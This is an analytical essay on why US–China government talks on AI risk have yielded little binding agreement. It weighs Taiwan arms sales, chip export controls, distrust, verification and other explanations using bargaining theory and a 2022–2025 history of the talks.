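# Taiwan, technology controls and the obstacles to US–China agreement on AI risk

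## The talks, the Taiwan dispute and the technology controls

The United States and China, the world's leaders in artificial intelligence, have held only occasional government talks on AI risk since 2024. These talks are separate from their negotiations over AI trade and investment. After the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years passed without another official conversation on the subject. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that gap remarkable, given how fast the technology was moving.

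Neither government denies the risks of AI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump's administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. A month later China's president, Xi Jinping, urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" in a speech in Shanghai. In September the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up the AI Dialogue, a standing official exchange on AI. They also agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes both agreements in the seventh of its eight summit results.

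Yet the two governments have agreed on very little that binds either of them. The September summit brought no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of this is yet a substantive agreement, meaning a commitment that changes what a government or its companies do,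 beyond a meeting, a shared statement or a contact line.

Observers disagree about why. Much of the argument is about Taiwan and US limits on China's access to technology.

### Taiwan and the arms sales

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China considers its territory. The United States has kept its position on the island ambiguous since establishing diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979. Under its "one China" policy, Washington acknowledges Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China but does not explicitly endorse it, according to PBS's *The best-case scenario for Taiwan from the Trump-Xi summit*. US officials have traditionally said that they do not support Taiwanese independence and oppose any one-sided change to the status quo. The United States also keeps informal ties with the island and sells it weapons.

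Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States is to make available the arms "necessary to enable Taiwan to maintain a sufficient self-defense capability", and the president and Congress judge what is sufficient. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan added the Six Assurances, a set of nonbinding principles, one of which is that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan.

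This explains why arms sales cause trouble more often than any other part of the dispute. A policy of ambiguity can stay unchanged for years, but weapons wear out and threats change, so every administration has to decide on new arms packages. The White House must also formally notify Congress of each large package, so the president periodically has to do something in public, on a known date, that Beijing regards as arming a part of China.

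The package now at issue is worth about $14 billion and includes air defence missiles. It would be the largest US arms sale to Taiwan, ahead of an $11 billion package from December 2025. Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, but the White House has not sent the formal notification, according to Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. They count this as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, and note that earlier pauses often came from American worries about losing Beijing's cooperation on other matters. The administration's stated reason this time is that US forces need the munitions for the Iran war, but Trump has given another. Asked in a May interview whether the sale would go ahead, he answered "It depends on China" and called it a good negotiating chip, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared During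 the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Trump was openly practising linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on what the other side does on another.

Beijing does the same. Xi told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that Beijing is believed to have warned in September that it would call off the Washington summit if the United States approved the package. The warning is not on the public record. The summit took place with the package still on hold. Glaser and Munk think the delay has a downside, because Beijing now takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing, and the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it is lifted.

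### What the technology controls restrict

The technology controls are US limits on China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power, and on trade with companies on US trade restriction lists. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls and has widened them intermittently since October 2022.

Most of the controls work through licences. An exporter who wants to send a controlled item to a restricted buyer must apply to the Bureau, which can approve or refuse. The administration can therefore tighten or loosen the controls by changing what it approves, without a new law. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He added that few Chinese orders had come in, because China was trying to build its own chips.

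US export rules require a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country, as Tech Times reported in *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with US technology can also count as an American export, so a factory in Taiwan has to observe the same limits as one in Arizona.

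The controls also cover chipmaking tools, to limit the chips China can produce for itself later as well as those its companies can buy now. The Bureau keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, including Huawei, to which exporters may not ship controlled American goods without a licence.

The newest controls cover rented computing power. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on them remotely in another company's data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the terms of a rule on this practice that took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's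 measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 750 H200 chips, each rated a little under 16,000. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk that chips will be diverted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as keeping sensitive technology from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security" and stopping buyers from using third countries to get around existing limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Morrison Foerster's lawyers more bluntly describe the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to get the computing power they need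 for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also the official who has spoken most about the AI Dialogue, so the Treasury is involved in both the restrictions and the talks.

### Six explanations for the thin results

The Taiwan explanation is that the dispute over the island, above all US arms sales, is the main obstacle to AI risk talks. The technology-controls explanation is that the main obstacle is the limits on chips and computing power. The Geneva talks give the second explanation some support, since the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted while the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But some people who think the controls matter would not relax them. Chris McGuire,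 who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that only maximum pressure through export controls will move Beijing on AI safety.

Others blame mutual distrust rather than any single dispute, with each side expecting the other to exploit whatever it gives away. Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy call the lack of trust the core constraint. An essay in China-US Focus argues that Chinese diplomats tend to treat trust as a condition for cooperating, while Western governments expect to build it along the way through rules and transparency. If that is right, Americans may offer a modest first step to earn trust, and their Chinese counterparts may decline it because they do not yet trust them.

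Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is a more technical obstacle. Governments can photograph missile silos from space, but it is much harder to see from outside what a company is training in a data centre. The two governments may also see the risk differently. The China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), traced the difference to the Communist Party's political goals. The agency that leads on Chinese AI standards sits under the Party's propaganda department.

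Finally, containment suspicion is the Chinese worry that "AI safety" is a pretext for holding back China's development. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the Chinese state broadcaster, publicly warned of this before the 2026 talks, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

### A ladder of outcomes

People who say that the United States and China have "agreed" on AI, or failed to, can mean very different things. The possible kinds of agreement can be ranked by how much they commit the two governments to do.

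1. A meeting. Officials exchange views, as they did in Geneva, and owe each other nothing afterwards.
2. A shared statement. Both governments declare the same principle. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. An incident channel. Each government undertakes to warn the other when something goes badly wrong.
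4. An exchange of testing methods. Each side shows the other how it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release.
5. Verified limits on development or use. A government stops doing something, or stops its companies doing it, and the other side can check.

The two countries have reached the second rung and part of the third. Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), judged the nuclear statement the most significant result of the talks up to then. But it changed little in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that neither president's policy depended on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The incident channel has been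 promised, but in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides have not yet reached the fourth rung, though Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

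Only the fifth rung is clearly a substantive agreement. The fourth is borderline because a government that commits to sharing its testing methods changes its conduct, but no company would have to build or release anything differently.

Not everyone wants the talks to aim for the most ambitious agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander think they should stay a regular exchange among technical experts, without aiming for a binding treaty or shared norms. McGuire would like them to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. A working incident channel would be a fair success by MacCarthy and Schonander's standard but a disappointment by McGuire's.

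### Three meanings of "deeper"

A similar confusion surrounds the claim that one barrier is "deeper" than another.

The deeper barrier is sometimes the trigger, the event that makes one side cancel or suspend talks. The arms package is the obvious candidate, given Beijing's reported threat in September. Finding a trigger means looking at what happened just before the talks stopped.

Sometimes the obstacle limits what an agreement can contain. Officials meet, but they want to discuss different things, or one side will offer nothing until it gets something in return. The Geneva talks seem to be an example. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

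Sometimes the deeper barrier is the one that would still block agreement if every other dispute were resolved. Verification is a strong candidate, although it may never have caused anyone to cancel a meeting. Even if Washington and Beijing settled Taiwan's future and the United States lifted every chip control, each government would still need a way to know that the other was not secretly training a model that their agreement prohibited.

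An obstacle can matter a great deal in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. The rule on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. That is some evidence that technology controls are a weak trigger, at least when both presidents want a summit, but it doesn't show how far the controls limit what Chinese officials will agree to in talks.

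The explanations also overlap, most plainly over Taiwan. The island makes a majority of the world's most advanced chips, as Chalfant noted in *Debatable* (2026), and the American controls apply to its factories. Beijing therefore claims the place that makes much of what Washington is trying to keep from China. The other explanations overlap too. Chinese officials suspect containment partly because of their experience of blacklists and export controls, and Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue because they reduce the confidence that the talks need. If Beijing walked out of a meeting a week after a new chip rule, the walkout would fit the technology-controls explanation, but it would fit distrust and suspicion of containment almost as well.

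## What each explanation predicts

Choosing between the explanations requires events that one allows and another rules out, so a walkout that fits three of them doesn't help. Bargaining theory, the branch of political science that studies why governments miss deals that would leave both better off, helps to identify such events.

### Why governments miss deals that would help both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war is expensive. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If they agree that the odds are even, each can expect $30 from fighting, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both. Why, then, don't governments share what they know, agree on realistic odds and avoid the cost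 of the war?

AI risk talks pose a milder version of the same puzzle. An AI accident or an attack by criminals using AI could hurt both countries, so there should be some rule that would make both safer.

Fearon found two good reasons why rational leaders could still fail to reach agreement. One is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as how much it cares about an issue, and has a reason to exaggerate. In his model, a government that can announce its vital interests without sacrificing anything gains nothing by doing so, because a government that cared only a little would make the same announcement and the other side would ignore both. His example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some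 blustering in St. Petersburg". Acts that require sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, reveal more because a government that cared little would not take them.

The other reason is commitment. Both sides may want a deal but know that one of them will later have an incentive to break it. The problem is worst when the thing they are trading is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, advanced chips that Washington releases now could strengthen Beijing's hand in every later negotiation, and Beijing has no way to bind itself not to use that strength. But Fearon adds that the danger of war arises only when even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change each side's odds of winning. Washington can license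 chips in small batches and stop if it dislikes the result, which it could not do with Taiwan.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and puts more weight on commitment.

Fearon is sceptical of claims that a dispute leaves no room for compromise, because governments can usually add side payments or bring in other issues. He traces most apparent deadlocks of this kind to domestic politics. People often describe Taiwan as such a dispute, and domestic politics may well make sovereignty over the island indivisible, but arms sales are divisible because Washington can change the size and timing of a package.

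### Bargaining and enforcement

Governments have to choose the terms of a deal before they can enforce it, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, built a model of the two stages together. In the enforcement stage each side can cheat for a while before the other notices, and once one side notices, cooperation ends for good. A government keeps its word if

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

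where Δ is how long cheating goes unnoticed, r is the yearly rate at which the government discounts the future, z is what the deal gives it each year, a is what it gains each year by cheating while the other side complies, and c is the yearly cost of having no deal.

Whether the deal survives depends heavily on a, the temptation to cheat. For illustration, if r is 10 per cent, z is 0.5, c is 1 and a is 2, the deal survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for almost seven years. If a is 20 instead, the deal survives only if the other side notices within about nine months. If a secretly trained AI model could give one country a decisive lead, an AI agreement would be much closer to the second case, and slow or uncertain checks would not be enough to sustain it.

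Leaders who expect that no deal would hold, Fearon argues, will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Serious bargaining over terms mostly happens where enforcement already looks manageable, so the negotiations that scholars can study make enforcement seem less important than it is. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has walked out of an AI meeting over verification is weak evidence that verification doesn't matter. The AI Dialogue, which has an agreed channel and no published terms, resembles the vague agreements Fearon describes, though two governments that had only just begun to talk might produce the same thing.

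Fearon also found that caring about the future can delay agreement. A government that expects to live with a rule for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one. In his example, where the better of two deals is worth 20 per cent more and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the model's slowest equilibrium. The delay grows as leaders become more patient and shrinks when the benefits of cooperating will soon expire. Washington and Beijing should therefore find a one-year arrangement on AI easier to reach than a permanent treaty with the same obligations.

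### Distrust without bad intentions

The security dilemma is the problem that one state's efforts to make itself safer can leave another state less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined when states can escape it. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does a state little harm and each side expects the other to cooperate. It is also more likely when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one.

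AI does badly on the last condition because a model that finds flaws in software so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker. The technology controls create a similar problem. American officials mean them as protection, but Beijing suspects containment. China's push to make its own chips then looks to Washington like a reason for more controls. If this drives the distrust, better intentions on either side will not remove it. It would help if each government could show that its precautions are purely defensive.

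### When Beijing would suspend talks

Linkage can be a threat or a trade. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known cases looked like attempts by a country to use its strength on one issue to get its way on another. But they argued that governments could also swap concessions across issues, so that both gain and more agreements become possible. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, likewise separated linkage by threat from linkage that benefits both sides. Suspending AI talks over an arms sale is a threat, while an offer of chips in return for AI limits would be a trade.

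Suppose, for illustration, that AI risk talks are worth 3 units to Beijing and that a US arms sale to Taiwan would do it 20 units of harm. Suspending the talks gives up the 3 units but has some probability, p, of deterring the sale, so it makes sense only if 20p is greater than 3, which means p must be above 0.15. If p is 0.1, the expected benefit of suspending is 2 and Beijing keeps talking. If p is 0.2, the expected benefit is 4 and Beijing suspends the talks.

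So a suspension over Taiwan also implies that the talks were worth less to Beijing than p × 20. If they had been worth 15, Beijing would have needed a 75 per cent chance of stopping the sale to justify walking out. It is unlikely to be that optimistic, since Washington has sold arms to Taiwan for decades over Chinese protests. Whenever Beijing suspends the talks over Taiwan, then, part of the cause is that it places a low value on them, even if an arms sale is the trigger. This also limits what Washington can learn from a suspension, because Beijing can show anger without giving up much when it leaves talks it values little.

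The calculation leaves some things out. Beijing usually protests after a sale is announced, when it is too late to stop it, so p is the chance of discouraging the next one. Stein also notes that threats differ in whether the threatened act can be undone, and suspended talks can resume within months. If Beijing loses only 1 from a short pause, a 5 per cent chance of success is enough to justify it. The value of p also depends on whether Washington wanted the talks, so Beijing's best targets are the channels that Washington values and Beijing doesn't.

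The same reasoning applies to technology controls. If Beijing walks out over arms sales but not over new chip rules, then either the chip rules hurt it less or it thinks walking out is less likely to change them.

Leaders can also refuse to link issues. President Richard Nixon made Japan restrict its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of US-occupied Okinawa. But he and his adviser Henry Kissinger resisted pressure to use linkage against Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles posed a similar threat. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) concludes that an executive's power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to impose it. If so, Xi and Trump could keep AI out of the Taiwan dispute if both wanted to.

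For a long time, there was little evidence that linkage helps governments reach agreement. Poast (2012) noted in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* that nobody had direct, systematic evidence beyond a few case studies, although Musgrave reports that Poast's earlier work had found substantial effects in European alliance and trade negotiations.

### Checks that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why arms control fails, because a state can let inspectors in and prove that it is complying. But inspectors also learn other things, and a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may show how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection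 does both.

They find this trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the obstruction made it look as if Iraq still had a weapons programme. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits in that period covered large warships, which states could count through spying. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers covered arms that each could monitor without the other's help.

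Another illustrative calculation shows how the trade-off can block a deal that both sides want. Suppose mutual restraint in some dangerous kind of AI development is worth 10 to each side, and each would lose 40 if the other cheated undetected. With light checks, the chance of undetected cheating is 0.3 and the loss from exposing secrets is 1. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40 + 1 = 13, which is more than 10, so the deal fails. With intrusive checks, the chance of undetected cheating falls to 0.1 but the loss from exposing secrets rises to 7, so the total is 11 and the deal still fails. If engineers find checks that catch cheating just as well but reveal less, reducing the loss from exposure to 3, the total is 7 and the deal holds.

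Tougher inspections reduced cheating but did not produce a deal. Political changes could make either deal hold. If better relations cut the chance of cheating under light checks from 0.3 to 0.2, the loss would be 9 and the original deal would hold. If a calmer Taiwan Strait made each side less worried about what the other might do with its secrets, and the loss from exposure under intrusive checks fell from 7 to 5, the total loss under that deal would also be 9 and it would hold too. Verification can therefore look like a purely technical barrier even when distrust and tension over Taiwan help determine whether a deal holds.

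AI has several of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. Inspectors need more access when a military activity closely resembles a civilian one, and secretive states lose more by letting them in. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states also hesitate to limit technologies with valuable civilian uses.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who oppose any agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy because the checks that would reassure them reveal too much. Their reply is persuasive when a deal is under discussion and the dispute is about inspections. It is weaker if leaders do not want a deal in the first place. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that both sides must be open to a bargain before enforcement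 becomes the problem.

### Six sets of predictions

For each explanation, the table below lists predictions that evidence could contradict. Rung numbers refer to the ladder of outcomes: a meeting (1), a shared statement (2), an incident channel (3), an exchange of testing methods (4) and verified limits (5).

| Explanation | What should stop talks | What should restart them | Rung it blocks | What would count against it | What would have to change |
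|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A large arms sale or another public US step towards Taipei | A hold on sales, or time after a sale | 1, and so all the others | Talks continue through a large sale, or a long hold on sales brings no substantive agreement | Washington restrains sales, or Beijing stops tying them to AI |
| Technology controls | A major new chip rule or blacklisting | New licences, or a pause in new rules | 4 and 5; in the strong version, 1 | Talks continue after new rules, or Beijing offers nothing more when Washington relaxes them | Washington relaxes the controls, or both sides handle them separately |
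| Mutual distrust | A broken promise or a spying scandal | Small promises that both sides keep | 3 to 5 | A binding deal with no earlier improvement in relations | A record of kept promises |
| Verification | Nothing, since officials can meet without it | Nothing, though better checks should deepen talks | 5 | Governments refuse limits that they could check safely | Checks that catch cheating and reveal little else |
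| Different views of the risk | Nothing sudden; meetings drift to other subjects and lapse | An accident or test result that alarms both | 4 and 5 | Both governments restrict the same dangers at home and still cannot agree | Shared evidence of the danger |
| Containment suspicion | US safety demands that arrive with new limits on China | US acceptance of equal limits on American companies | 4 and 5 | Beijing accepts AI limits while the controls stay, or refuses limits that bind both sides equally | Terms that cost American companies as much as Chinese ones |

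A long hold on arms sales to Taiwan is a good test of the Taiwan explanation. If AI risk talks go ahead during the hold but produce no binding agreement, Taiwan may still explain when officials meet, but something else must also limit what they agree to. Relaxing chip controls would test the technology-controls explanation in the same way.

Domestic policy helps distinguish suspicion of containment from a different view of the risk. A government that takes a danger seriously but suspects American motives can be expected to regulate the danger at home and refuse to negotiate about it abroad. A government that sees little danger can be expected neither to regulate it nor to negotiate about it. Distrust is harder to distinguish from difficulty with verification, because good checks are supposed to make trust unnecessary. But if a government rejected checks that were both reliable and safe, it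 would have to be objecting to the limits themselves or to the country proposing them.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

There are so few cases that six explanations can easily fit them all. The long gap after Geneva could equally be due to anger over Taiwan, resentment of chip rules or a lack of interest.

The shocks also tend to coincide. An administration that takes a hard line on China may approve arms for Taiwan and tighten chip rules within months of each other, and a summit can soften both policies at once. Changes of leadership are another possible cause. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has argued that uncertainty from domestic political changes, including leadership transitions, can create opportunities for arms control. If talks resume after a new president takes office, the cause may be the new president's policies on Taiwan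 and chips or the change of president itself.

Governments' stated reasons are of limited help. If Beijing says it has suspended talks because of Taiwan, that may be true, or Taiwan may be a respectable excuse for leaving talks it never much wanted. A complaint about chip rules could be an opening demand in a negotiation. American statements need the same caution, since officials may blame Chinese intransigence for the failure of talks that their own side neglected. By Fearon's reasoning, a stated reason deserves more weight the more a government gives up to act on it. Cancelling a summit that Xi wanted would be better evidence of how much Taiwan matters than cancelling a meeting of mid-level officials.

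The biggest problem with counting suspensions is that a successful threat doesn't produce one. If Beijing warns that an arms sale will end the talks and Washington delays the sale because of the warning, the talks go ahead and the record shows no disruption, even though Taiwan affected the outcome. Counting suspensions therefore understates Taiwan's importance whenever threats work, just as counting failed negotiations understates the importance of verification. Washington might equally delay a sale for its own reasons, however, so a delay alone doesn't show that a threat worked.

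Fearon recommends a partial remedy, which is to study an issue over a long period, including the years when nobody negotiated. Comparing AI talks with other US–China channels also helps, because an arms sale can disrupt military, climate and AI talks alike, while the difficulty of checking what happens inside a data centre affects only AI. If climate talks stop and restart on the same dates as AI talks, shared causes are the likelier explanation for the timing. That would still leave open whether AI talks would have achieved more without the interruptions.

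## The talks from 2022 to 2025

If arms sales or chip rules stop AI risk talks, the talks should break off soon after a sale or a rule. Dated accounts that both governments published of most of their meetings between 2022 and 2025 make it possible to check this. But for much of that period there were no AI risk talks for a sale or a rule to stop.

### From the first chip controls to Woodside

The US Commerce Department announced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools on October 7, 2022. Relations were already poor, because Beijing had suspended several official channels that August after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. None of those channels dealt with AI risk, so the controls did not interrupt any talks on it. Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the controls were announced but did not agree to start AI talks.

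The next round of controls is a better test. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the limits, and China's foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition and a market economy, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had defended his decision to invite China against criticism at home. Beijing could have shown its displeasure by staying away, with little harm to itself.

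China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On November 1 he shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its controls on chip exports to China 15 days earlier. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed the risks of AI and promised international cooperation on them. Wu also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Will Henshall of Time that this alluded to the chip restrictions.

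Two weeks later, on November 15, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Unofficial dialogues had helped prepare for this agreement. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run one on AI and national security since 2019 (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) doubted that AI would have been among the summit's seven results without such dialogues.

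Beijing agreed to its first official AI risk talks 29 days after Washington tightened the chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the technology-controls explanation, that a major new rule stops the two sides from meeting at all. The controls may even have helped. Drexel suggested that if China's leaders thought the restrictions made it impossible to keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow American AI down. But the two presidents also agreed that day to restore military contacts and cooperation against drugs, so the AI talks may have been part of a general improvement in relations.

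### Geneva, May 2024

The Woodside agreement took six months to lead to a meeting. In January 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, worked on the arrangements in Bangkok. Sullivan said openly that more controls were coming. "As the technology evolves, our controls have to evolve," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

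Washington also kept arming Taiwan while diplomats prepared for the Geneva meeting. It approved a $300 million sale of military electronics and related services in December 2023 and another worth $75 million in February 2024. In April Biden signed a law that set aside $2 billion in military financing for the island. The meeting still took place on May 14.

US officials played down the meeting beforehand. According to Breaking Defense, they told reporters that they were not looking for a joint statement and that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". One aim was to compare how the two countries define "risk" and "safety", according to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024). China's foreign ministry published an agreed agenda with a wider scope. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*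 (2024) lists the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item allowed the Chinese delegation to raise export controls within the agenda.

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the White House senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the Americans. Their delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

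Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. The official delegation lists are less lopsided. Yang's team included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. The two delegations differed in who led them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that a regional department led for China instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. It concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had seen climate talks. If so, the AI talks were also likely to suffer when the wider relationship worsened.

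The governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes the discussion as "candid and constructive". According to the statement, the Americans stressed that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, describes the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. According to that account, Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance, which the American statement does not mention, and took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI. Both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks, and neither gave a date for another meeting.

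Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Economist reported in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls.

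The rest of the evidence suggests that the Chinese officials did not flatly refuse to discuss AI risk. According to the Chinese account, both sides presented their views on AI risks and how to govern them. The Japan Times reported that both stressed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by computers. Sullivan, who had no reason to flatter Beijing, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results but did identify critical areas of risk for further work. Most likely the Chinese officials talked about AI risk without much enthusiasm and kept returning to chips.

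Their reasons are unclear. They may have wanted relief from the controls in exchange for a serious conversation, or they may have found the American agenda uninteresting and used the time to complain about something they cared about more. Sullivan thinks Beijing saw extreme risks as "a bit abstract" because it was more concerned with putting AI to use across the economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its dangers, as they claimed to be. In either case, Beijing attended the meeting already knowing that the controls were not negotiable.

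### Why no second round followed

A week after the Geneva meeting, analysts at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies warned that unrelated disputes could derail any later AI talks (RSIS 2024). Two months after the meeting, such a dispute derailed another channel.

On July 17, 2024, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said Beijing would hold off on a new round of consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. Lin blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, as quoted in English by DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that the decision undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race.

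After the consultations of November 6, 2023, Washington approved two arms packages for Taiwan that winter, followed by $300 million in F-16 parts on June 5, 2024, and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions on June 18 (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The four sales totaled a little over $1 billion, and the last came 29 days before Lin's announcement.

Beijing may have suspended the consultations because of the arms sales, or it may have used the sales to explain a silence that was already embarrassing. The two sides had not held a second meeting in eight months, and in January a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing nuclear risks, as SpaceWar reported. Lin was responding to a journalist who had asked about American accusations that China was refusing to engage, according to Xinhua's *China: US responsible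 for breakdown in arms control consultations* (2024). The suspension did not cover all nuclear communication, and the two countries notified each other of intercontinental missile launches that year for the first time.

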